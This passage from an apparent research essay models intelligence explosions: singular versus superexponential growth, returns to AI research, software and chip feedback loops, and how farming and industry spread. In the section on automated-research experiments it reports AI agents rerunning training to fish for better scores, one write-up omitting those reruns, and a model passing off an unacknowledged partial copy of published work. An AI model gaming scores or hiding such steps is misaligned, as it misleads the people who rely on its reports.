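When r equals 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the previous one. At r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which gives Davidson's curve. At r = 1.3, each doubling takes 81% as long, and the curve becomes vertical after about 5.3 times the length of the first doubling. A follower whose lag always equals the leader's next doubling time is behind by a factor of about 1.8 at r = 1.3, compared with 1.5 at r = 2.

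For automated AI research, Ord derives r from two opposing effects. Progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly progress slows as the easy ideas run out. If the researchers are AI systems on a fixed stock of chips, making the software twice as efficient doubles their number, and r equals 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore superexponential only if λ exceeds β.

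This treats λ as constant regardless of the number of researchers, an assumption that Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The millionth doubling of a research staff seems unlikely to help as much as the first. Epoch AI concludes that automating research would still probably produce an explosion, but perhaps a later one.

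### What limits change

No real economy reaches infinite output, so something must limit growth before the curve becomes vertical. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes limits on how high a quantity can go from limits on how fast it can rise, either in absolute terms or as a percentage. These limits affect a lead very differently. The table again uses Solomonoff's timings and assumes a follower six months behind.

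| Limit | Shape of later growth | Leader's output relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| None | Vertical after four years | Rises without end |
| Doubling takes at least one month | Exponential | Settles at 64 |
| Output rises by at most a fixed amount each year | Straight line | Falls slowly towards 1 |
| Output stays below 1,000 times its starting level | Flat | Peaks at 126, then returns to 1 |

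In the last case, the leader reaches the ceiling about a day and a half before its curve would have become vertical, when the follower's output has grown only eightfold. The follower reaches the ceiling six months later and does most of its catching up near the end. Three months after the leader stops growing, its output is still more than 60 times the follower's. A ceiling makes the lead temporary, but six months might be long enough for the leader to make it permanent by other means. Forethought gives the example of a country that uses a temporary economic lead to claim most of the solar system's energy.

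Ord thinks it particularly likely that each round of AI improvement will always take some minimum time. If each round also raises capability by the same percentage, which he finds quite plausible, this minimum caps the percentage growth rate. An intelligence explosion might then begin at the steady exponential rate of human research and accelerate as AI takes over more of the work. Once AI did all of it, growth would settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off as improvements ran out. A fixed lag puts a follower at a growing disadvantage during the acceleration, but the disadvantage stops growing when growth is exponential again and disappears at the plateau. How far a leader gets ahead then depends on the growth rate in the faster exponential phase, so the simple formula 2^(L/D) applies again.

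*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. The length of the development cycle limits how fast AI research can amplify itself, and the rising difficulty of research can later end the amplification. The paper also finds that research organisations that share improvements can be self-amplifying as a group even when none of them is alone. In that situation, a company that stopped sharing to get ahead, and lost access to the others' work in return, would stop accelerating.

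### Superexponential and singular growth

Ord calls growth "singular" if it reaches infinity at a definite date. The growth rate can keep rising without this happening. Trammell and Korinek make the same distinction in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound over time, while in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

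Ord shows that growth can be superexponential without being singular. The two coincide under the law dA/dt = k × A^r, where any r above 1 gives singular growth, but this is a quirk of the formula. Under a general law dA/dt = f(A), growth is superexponential if f(A)/A eventually exceeds every fixed number. Adding up the time needed for each small increase in A gives the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If this total is finite, growth is singular and the curve becomes vertical. For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the total is 1. For f(A) = A × log(A), the total is infinite, and A grows as an exponential of an exponential, but the curve never becomes vertical.

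Few laws fall in this intermediate zone as long as growth is continuous. But an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything, so improvement comes in steps. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. Suppose A starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it, giving 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on. If every generation takes six months, A is still finite at every date. This is true however large the steps are, because only finitely many of them fit into a finite time.

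A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. In Solomonoff's example, generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, which adds up to four years. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the sum is infinite and there is no singularity, however large the improvements are. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the sum is finite, and even tiny improvements produce a singularity as long as they add up to infinity. Ord concludes that singular growth depends much more on shrinking generation times than on the size of the improvements.

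Doubling times can fall towards zero without a singularity. In the sequence above, they do so because each generation multiplies A by more than the last, although every generation still takes six months. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time itself close to zero. By this reasoning, a feedback loop normally produces superexponential growth without a singularity.

A leader can get further and further ahead of its followers without a singularity. In the same sequence, a follower one generation behind is at 1 when the leader is at 2, at 2 when the leader is at 6, and at 42 when the leader is at 1,806. The ratio between them goes from 2 to 3 to 7 to 43. Under Ord's result, there is no definite date by which every fixed co-option time must be too long, but any fixed co-option time still becomes too long eventually if growth stays superexponential. That would not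 happen if the growth rate stopped rising or if followers got faster too.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and automates 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and takes such dates as the point before which some other force must take over. The simulation is evidence that growth could speed up dramatically within six years, but the model cannot describe the final approach to the singularity, when a leader's advantage over a slow follower becomes extreme.

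### Why measurements cannot settle it

Accelerating growth is not enough to identify a singularity. Ord describes a measure of AI capability that rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This growth accelerates forever, but capability is finite at every date.

A Davidson curve with the same first doubling time, about 3.7 months, becomes vertical after 7.4 months. The curve that never becomes vertical reaches its second doubling sooner, after 5.3 months against 5.6, and also its third, after 6.4 months against 6.5. The Davidson curve doesn't get ahead until the fourth doubling. Someone who watched capability rise eightfold and assumed that the faster curve was the one that would become vertical would pick the wrong curve, less than a month before the other became vertical.

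Even perfectly precise measurements of current growth could not settle whether it is singular, because that depends on the entire future relationship between capability and progress. Weak growth over one range can be offset by stronger growth later. Ord still counts some local measurements as evidence. An explosion is more likely if a 1% rise in capability currently raises the speed of progress by more than 1%. But this is weak evidence unless we also know how the relationship is changing. Real measurements are also noisy, and small errors matter most when growth is close to the borderline. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) therefore adds randomness to the standard law, which cannot be used by itself to estimate how uncertain the singularity's date is or how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

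The choice of measure can also mislead. Engineers often describe reliability by the average time between failures. If an AI system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, this average becomes infinite, even though the system's accuracy has only risen from nearly 100% to 100%. Ord thinks the same could happen with the time horizons published by the research group METR, which measure the length of computer tasks AI systems can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, but the system might still lack creativity or learn slowly. It would also give little information about world product, the quantity that matters for outgrowing anyone.

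Generation time is easier to measure, and Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it, especially for the main training runs. Generation time also sets a minimum wait between jumps when a leader needs a better AI for its next jump, because getting one takes at least one full loop. A loop could take seconds if it improves the software around a model, months if it improves the way the company trains new models, or decades if it requires a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops also make progress.

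## How soon one jump in AI could follow another

If a leader needs better AI for its next jump, the gap between modes depends on which parts of AI development the leader can still improve and whether each improvement brings the next one sooner.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes three loops in which better AI leads to better AI. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other software used to build later AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so later AI runs on better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the chip factories and mine the raw materials, so later AI runs on more chips.

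The table uses a measure called effective compute, which combines hardware and software. Doubling the number of chips doubles effective compute, and so does software that needs half as much computation for the same result.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Room to increase effective compute | Chance that the loop would accelerate by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model | A trillionfold | 50% |
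| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | A millionfold | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 100,000-fold with energy available on Earth | 80% |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three. These are rough judgements. They assume that AI already does all the work in the loop, and that regulation and conflict don't interfere.

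The trillionfold figure for software is especially uncertain. It is based on the assumptions that the first AI as good as top human experts takes 10^29 operations to train, about 100,000 times as many as a person needs to learn, and that software could then become ten million times more efficient than the brain. If that first AI took fewer operations to train, software would have less room to improve. At 10^26 operations, for example, it could improve only about a billionfold.

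Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the order the table lists them. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect the data they need to automate it by watching their own staff work. Chip research depends on physical tests and on specialists at other companies, who often pass on their skills through apprenticeships. Chip production needs capable robots, and progress in robotics has been slow.

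This order matters for locality because the loops need resources controlled by different people. A software intelligence explosion runs on chips and algorithms that the leader already has, so one company could go through it without much help. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Better chips require the cooperation of firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and making far more of them requires mines, construction and power stations in many countries. Once a leader depends on chip production, it can hardly continue without bringing much of the world's industry into the new mode.

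### Returns to research effort

Better software lets the same chips do more research, but the next improvement may also take more research to find, so the feedback loop doesn't necessarily speed up. Whether it does depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles, which economists call the returns to research. Returns above 1 are equivalent to λ exceeding β in Ord's formula for AI research on a fixed stock of chips.

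Suppose a company has done 1,000 researcher-years of work so far, and its AI systems now do another 1,000 each year. If the returns are 1, the company needs 1,000 more researcher-years to double its software's efficiency, which takes a year. The same chips then do 2,000 researcher-years of work annually. The next doubling needs 2,000 more, so it also takes a year. If the returns are 2, the first doubling needs 414 researcher-years and the second needs 586. The improved AI finishes the second in three and a half months.

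| Returns to research | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3½ months | 2½ months |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects published estimates of the returns. Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 for computer chess. For image recognition, Davidson and Houlden estimated 1.2, and Ho and Whitfill estimated 1.26. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is 1.89, and it is the only one of these estimates whose range (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli's own central estimate is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

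Small differences between these numbers have large effects on timing. In 2025, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability was falling about threefold a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), so efficiency doubled every seven or eight months. If full automation immediately cuts that doubling time to two months, the returns then stay constant, and AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work, software improves as follows.

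| Returns to research | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess) | 3.4 years | Over 300 years |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 16 months | 3 years |
| 1.2 (image recognition) | 13 months | 18 months |
| 1.89 (language models) | 7 months | 7 months |

The times in the last row are too short to be realistic. With returns of 1.89, the tenth doubling would take about three days, but training a new model takes about three months. Developers can make some improvements without retraining, but once those ran out, training time would limit how fast AI could improve.

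### Objections to a software explosion

Most of the dispute is about whether AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could really keep the returns above 1.

One reason for doubt is that researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. A million AI researchers sharing enough chips for a thousand would spend much of their time waiting for results. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 comes from comparing gains in efficiency with the growth of research staff, but companies were also buying more chips during those years. If chips and staff matter equally and grew about equally fast, then the returns with a fixed stock of chips are only about 0.5, and progress slows down.

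The usual reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers also disagree about how far labour can replace computing power. Tadepalli cites estimates by Whitfill and Wu that range from no substitution to easy substitution.

Experiments that use less computing power are less useful if many ideas only help in very large models. Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli also reports, retrained old model designs with and without certain innovations. They could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that depend on scale. A company whose computing power did not grow would have gained a factor of only about 2.6. If future progress followed the same pattern, the returns would be about 0.1 and a software explosion would be impossible.

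Software's contribution is larger by another measure. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons, and more computing power for the rest. Even by that estimate, a company with a fixed stock of chips would lose the larger of the two sources of progress.

Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. AI companies can only remove duplicated text from their training data once, and they have already found a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The estimates of returns allow for this, because they measure how much research past gains required, but the difficulty could rise faster in future. Forethought replies that software is still far from its physical limits, but the returns could fall below 1 long before software reaches them.

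Another objection is that people may still have to do some research tasks. If AI speeds up nine tenths of the work without limit, the remaining tenth takes up nearly all the time, which economists call a Baumol effect. In the simplest case, where doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, human researchers can spend all their time on that tenth and get at most ten times as much research done.

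### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli turns this objection into a model. It separates efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing power yields on tasks that AI can do, from capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do at all. Standard models combine the two in one number. This implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

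The company in the model has a fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed stock of chips that does as much work as X researchers. AI can do a share α of the tasks. The company's total research can exceed neither of two limits:

L + X and L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for slow progress on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. At that value, AI that does half the tasks could raise research output at most sixfold, and AI that does 90% of them could raise it at most about 370-fold, however many chips the company has. But if the chips supply only three times as much labour as the human staff, output can rise to at most four times its original level, because total labour (L + X) is only four times what it was.

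A software explosion therefore needs fast progress in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency gains alone still leave some tasks to people, and those tasks limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli gets efficiency returns of 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year, both in logarithms. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Given how human completion times vary across METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45, with a range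 of 0.60 to 8.22.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only capability was in 7%, and both were in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. The more robust result is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of draws. The central estimate for efficiency is so close to the threshold that a 6% reduction would rule out an explosion in the model.

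The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look too likely. In the model, AI never does all of the tasks, and AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions counts only as a gain in efficiency. Changing either of these could make an explosion more likely.

The capability estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that only length makes a task hard for AI. METR's newer results suggest otherwise. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If tasks that need good judgement are hard to automate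 even when they are short, capability might be the real bottleneck.

### Experiments on automated AI research

Several groups have asked AI agents to do research by themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave models the problem behind a recent paper but not the paper itself. The paper's human researchers had invented Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a training method that beat a strong existing one, and compared their gains with SDPO's. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

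Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method also slowed training considerably. After correcting for this and excluding gains from repeated runs, Epoch AI credited Sol with 15%. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but Sol's write-up did not mention them.

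The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra scored best with an unacknowledged partial copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out. This is a single task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models of a year earlier would have.

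In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied in work not yet published, and asked those researchers to judge the agents' papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the team recorded its predictions before the agents started. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both papers. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. Two questions are a small sample, but this method tests research judgement more directly than a benchmark score can.

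The AI company Prime Intellect also cut its agents off from the internet, after agents in earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas. Some models chose and interpreted experiments much better than others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones.

Agents do much better when the goal is clear. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, after a fairly vague instruction. According to OpenAI's figures from November 2026, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finished 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

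Together, the experiments suggest that in 2026 AI could do much of the work of AI research but could not run the whole process alone. People still had to recognise good ideas and notice worthless results. A leader with such AI could speed up its research a great deal, but the speed of its human researchers would still limit how soon it could make another jump.

### How much AI already speeds up research

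AI can accelerate research long before it replaces researchers. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring this effect and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The fullest public summary of the figures is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

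Other choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. The trend in released models looks steadier. Epoch AI finds that the best public models have improved linearly since September 2024, gaining about 14 points a year on its capabilities index, although Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored above that trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models included. He also reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

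Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than twice the research labour. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, and AI has mainly sped up the improvement of algorithms. If better algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress, algorithms would now have to improve two and a half to three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. If labour and experiments are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

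Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure. Other estimates from 2026 are much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. In July, METR (2026) used a report that Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code. If coding took half their time before AI, a standard formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The estimates cover different months and kinds of work, but those differences explain little of the range from 1.6 to 12.

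Even doubling the pace would fall far short of the jumps in Hanson's data, which were roughly a hundredfold or more. On Cotra's assumptions about algorithms and experiments, a hundredfold faster pace would require algorithms to improve 150 to 200 times as fast. That would take 22,000 to 40,000 times as much research labour, even if ideas did not get harder to find. Hiring people could not supply that much labour, but AI could supply it on the same chips after about 15 doublings of efficiency, which is well within the trillionfold improvement that Forethought thinks possible.

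### The range of gaps

The returns to research also determine how many such jumps software could provide. A jump here means a hundredfold rise in the speed of software progress, again starting from a doubling time of two months. With returns of 1.2, the jump takes about 18 months and uses up all of the trillionfold improvement available in software. The leader then needs better or more chips to jump again. With returns of 1.07, software progress speeds up only about sixfold before it reaches that limit.

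With returns of 1.89, the first jump takes seven months and uses about 14 doublings, which leaves room for nearly two more. The formula puts the second jump only two days after the first, but a leader that has to train a new model would wait about three months. It could jump again sooner only if the AI had found a way to shorten training, or if changes to existing models were enough.

If software progress sped up a hundredfold, the growth of the leader's output might rise by much less. An AI company can't double its factories every week just because its algorithms improve that fast. For an explosion in output, the gap could be longer than these figures, because the leader has to put each generation of AI to use in the physical economy.

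Forethought's scenarios cover a similar range. In the rapid scenario, software efficiency rises a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips. The chip loops then start before software progress noticeably slows, so one jump could follow another within months. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows. The chip loops start slowly and accelerate later, which suggests a gap of years. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology accelerates by itself, so the leader has no early jump, and growth picks up only when all three loops work together.

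The sources support gaps from about three months to several years, and shorter ones only if AI changes how developers train models. If co-option takes five years, a gap of a few months would clearly keep the explosion local. A gap of several years could be shorter or longer than five years, so the explosion might not stay local.

Full automation produces a burst of progress even if the software loop then slows down. With returns of 0.83 and an initial doubling time of two months, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in 3.4 years. By then, each doubling takes more than eight months, slightly longer than a doubling took human researchers in 2025. Forethought estimates that the leader's gain is about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The leader then has no fast way to make another gain of that size through software alone.

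The chip loops could still accelerate, but each round would take many months if it needed new chip technology and years if it needed new factories. Better AI might shorten these delays, but the leader would still depend on suppliers in other countries, who could charge heavily or insist on access to the AI. Meanwhile, rivals would have years to copy the leader's software, which would have almost stopped improving.

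## How long farming and industry took to spread

Two past changes of growth mode left enough evidence to estimate how long the new mode took to spread to the rest of the world. People in the Near East took up farming more than 10,000 years ago, and Britain began to industrialise in the eighteenth century. Each change began in a small region and spread to most of the world's production before anyone found a faster mode, though with industry the margin may turn out to be small.

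### Farming

*Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) uses radiocarbon dates to estimate roughly when people first farmed at 735 early farming sites in Europe, Anatolia and the Near East, and compares each site's age with its distance from likely places of origin. The relation is close to a straight line, so farming advanced at a fairly steady speed, somewhere between 0.6 and 1.3 km a year. Farming began to spread between 10,000 and 11,500 years ago and took more than 3,000 years to reach north-west Europe.

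The usual explanation for such a slow, steady pace is a "wave of advance". Farming families fill the land around them, some of their children settle a little further out, and their grandchildren do the same. The front then moves at a speed of

v = √(a × m / T) / (1 + a × T / 2)

where a is the yearly growth rate of a population on new land, m is the average squared distance that people move in a generation, and T is the length of a generation. Studies of small farming societies suggest growth of about 3.2% a year, a typical move of 39 km and a generation of 32 years, which gives 0.8 km a year. The full range of plausible values gives 0.6 to 1.1 km a year, close to the speed of the real front.

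A population that grows by 3.2% a year doubles in about 22 years, some forty times as fast as the farming mode in Hanson's data, which doubled every 909 years. The two figures are compatible because only the farmers at the edge had new land to fill. Behind them the land was full, and growth was far slower. Fast growth at the edge did not bring a fast spread because, in the formula, speed rises with the square root of the growth rate at most. Farmers who multiplied four times as fast would have advanced no more than twice as fast.

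Archaeologists long disagreed about whether farmers replaced Europe's foragers or foragers learned to farm. Replacement is a form of absorption, because the land passes to the farmers' descendants, whereas learning is diffusion. Ancient DNA now points mostly to replacement. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) simulates individual farmers and foragers who move around, have children and sometimes learn from each other, and compares their ancestry with that of 618 early European farmers. In the simulations that match, fewer than one farmer in a thousand converts a forager to farming each year, and the two groups hardly ever have children together. Modern Europeans still get 10% to 15% of their ancestry from the foragers.

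Farmers seem to have replaced foragers more by outgrowing them than by conquering them. In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar kind of model to the genomes of 67 prehistoric people from the inland route into central Europe. They estimate that the farming population was about five times as large as the foraging one and that competition between the two was limited. Farmers and foragers had contact for more than 3,000 years along the way from the Balkans to Denmark, and they mixed more over time.

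Imitation may have mattered more in some regions. Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*, used 918 sites to map how fast farming spread locally and found that it slowed in northern Europe, in the Alps and west of the Black Sea. His model gives speeds of 0.68 to 1.48 km a year for migration alone and 0.03 to 0.66 km a year for imitation alone, so he concludes that foragers in the slow regions learned farming from their neighbours. This inference is rather shaky, because Near Eastern crops had to adapt to colder places, which would have delayed migrants too, and LaPolice and colleagues find that speed is weak evidence of how much learning went on. The case for imitation looks stronger in southern Africa. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* attributes the spread of farming and herding there mainly to foragers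 who took them up themselves.

If Fort's speeds are right, absorption was faster in most of Europe. Foragers could have kept their land by learning to farm, but farmers usually arrived before the foragers had learned how.

People in China and the Americas domesticated their own crops, so farming did not have to reach them from the Near East. At a kilometre a year, Near Eastern farmers would have needed about 6,000 years to reach the Yellow River. Independent invention shortened the co-option time for the world as a whole and kept any one population from taking over all of it. In Hanson's preferred fit, farming overtook hunting as the larger part of world product in 4856 BC, roughly 4,000 years after farming began to spread from the Near East and more than 6,000 years before Britain industrialised.

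### Industry

British output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by about 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. Before the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, the Netherlands was the only other country where income per head had grown substantially. According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, a research project at Oxford, other countries had begun to copy Britain's industrial revolution by the late nineteenth century. By the early twentieth century, the United States had overtaken Britain in income per head.

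Britain kept its lead for little more than a century. The United States and Germany passed it mainly by moving workers out of agriculture and improving their services, and much less by gaining on British factories. Once Britain had fallen behind, it too could borrow technology. South Korea and Taiwan began to grow very fast only after the Second World War, and China did so nearly 200 years after Britain.

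Economists have also measured how individual technologies spread. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster. This average describes when a technology arrives, but a country can have a technology without using it much. A country that opened its first railway ten years after Britain could still end up with less track per person than one that opened its first 40 years after Britain.

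Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, separate how late 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries from how intensively countries then used them. In their data, a technology's use follows roughly the same curve everywhere, except that the curve starts later in some countries and stays lower in others. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) summarizes the main results. Over two centuries, the delay before a new technology reached poor countries shrank towards the delay in rich ones, but poor countries fell further behind in how intensively they used the technologies they had. Late arrival explains a significant part of the widening income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and low use explains the widening in the twentieth.

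Estimates of co-option time can differ greatly depending on whether they measure when a technology arrives or when it is widely used. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), which draws on the same data, reports that the internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. But smartphones, which are cheap compared with factories, took about 15 years to reach half of Sub-Saharan Africa. Use matters more for co-option, because a country's first computer does not bring its workers and land into a new growth mode.

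Poor countries catch up in their use of each technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that differences in use between countries shrink by about 4% a year, which halves them in 17 years. These gaps close three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But the same countries tend to come last in one technology after another. This may be how a country can close the gap in railways and telephones and still fall behind overall, because rich countries have moved on to newer technologies by the time it catches up.

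Part of the delay may be due to some countries' limited contact with more productive firms. In a model by Alvarez, Buera and Lucas, firms learn from the foreign firms that sell in their country. *The Global Diffusion of Ideas* (Buera and Oberfield, 2020) extends this model. In the extended model, a firm that learns from another with productivity q gets an idea with productivity z × q^β, where z is the firm's own random contribution and β measures how much the other firm's productivity carries over. If β is 0.5, learning from a firm four times as productive doubles the average productivity of the resulting ideas.

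In the original model β is 1, so quality carries over in full. Even a little trade then gives a country almost all the catching up that trade can provide, because the best foreign firms already sell there. Buera and Oberfield find that intermediate values of β explain more of postwar growth. Their model accounts for more than a third of productivity growth in China, South Korea and Taiwan. On this view, a country that trades little can remain outside a growth mode for a very long time, then join fairly quickly once it opens up.

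### What Britain gained

Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, according to Forethought. This was a large gain for a first mover, but Britain's share was still far below half. It must have started at 12.5% or less to rise eightfold, and the rest of Western Europe was soon growing too.

Davidson uses the British case to suggest that a similar rise could give the United States about 70% of world output. The United States now produces 25% of world output, or one unit for every three produced elsewhere. If that ratio rose eightfold, it would produce eight units for every three produced elsewhere, or 73% of the total. Britain stayed far from economic dominance partly because it started so small. The United States or China would start with a much larger share, so the British precedent is less reassuring than it first appears.

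The countries slowest to industrialize stayed behind for a very long time. In 1800, income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth, according to Coefficient Giving. An average difference in growth of only 0.7 percentage points a year since 1800 is enough to widen a gap fivefold. If income per head in the richest countries grows by 2% a year, a 25-fold difference amounts to more than 160 years of growth.

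Mali has little effect on the co-option time, which measures how long it takes a new growth mode to absorb most of the world's resources rather than most of its countries. The mode can account for most of world product while hundreds of millions of people have barely joined it.

### The spread against the wait

Hanson's fits let us measure the spread of farming and of industry the same way, from the first local jump until the new mode contributed more to world product than the old. The table starts farming at about 8800 BC, the middle of Pinhasi and colleagues' range, and industry at 1781, when British growth picked up. The industrial figures are a range because industry becomes the largest contributor in 1903 in Hanson's four-term sum and in 2020 in the CES fit.

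| | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the old mode | 224,000 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time of the new mode | 909 years | 15 years |
| Time until the new mode dominated world product | about 4,000 years | 120 to 240 years |
| The same time in doublings of the new mode | 4.4 | 8 to 16 |
| The same time as a share of the old doubling time | 2% | 13% to 26% |
| Wait until the next jump | about 10,500 years | at least 245 years |

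Farming spread to most of the world long before any group moved on to industry. The time from the start of farming to the start of industry was more than two and a half times as long as farming took to spread. If the test is whether most of the world joined before the next jump, the explosion did not stay local. Within Europe, though, the early farmers' descendants took over most of the land before the foragers learned to farm. By a stricter test that counts only diffusion, in which foragers take up farming themselves, the gains there stayed with the early farmers and their descendants. These farmers lived in thousands of separate villages with no common government, so no single actor ended up in control.

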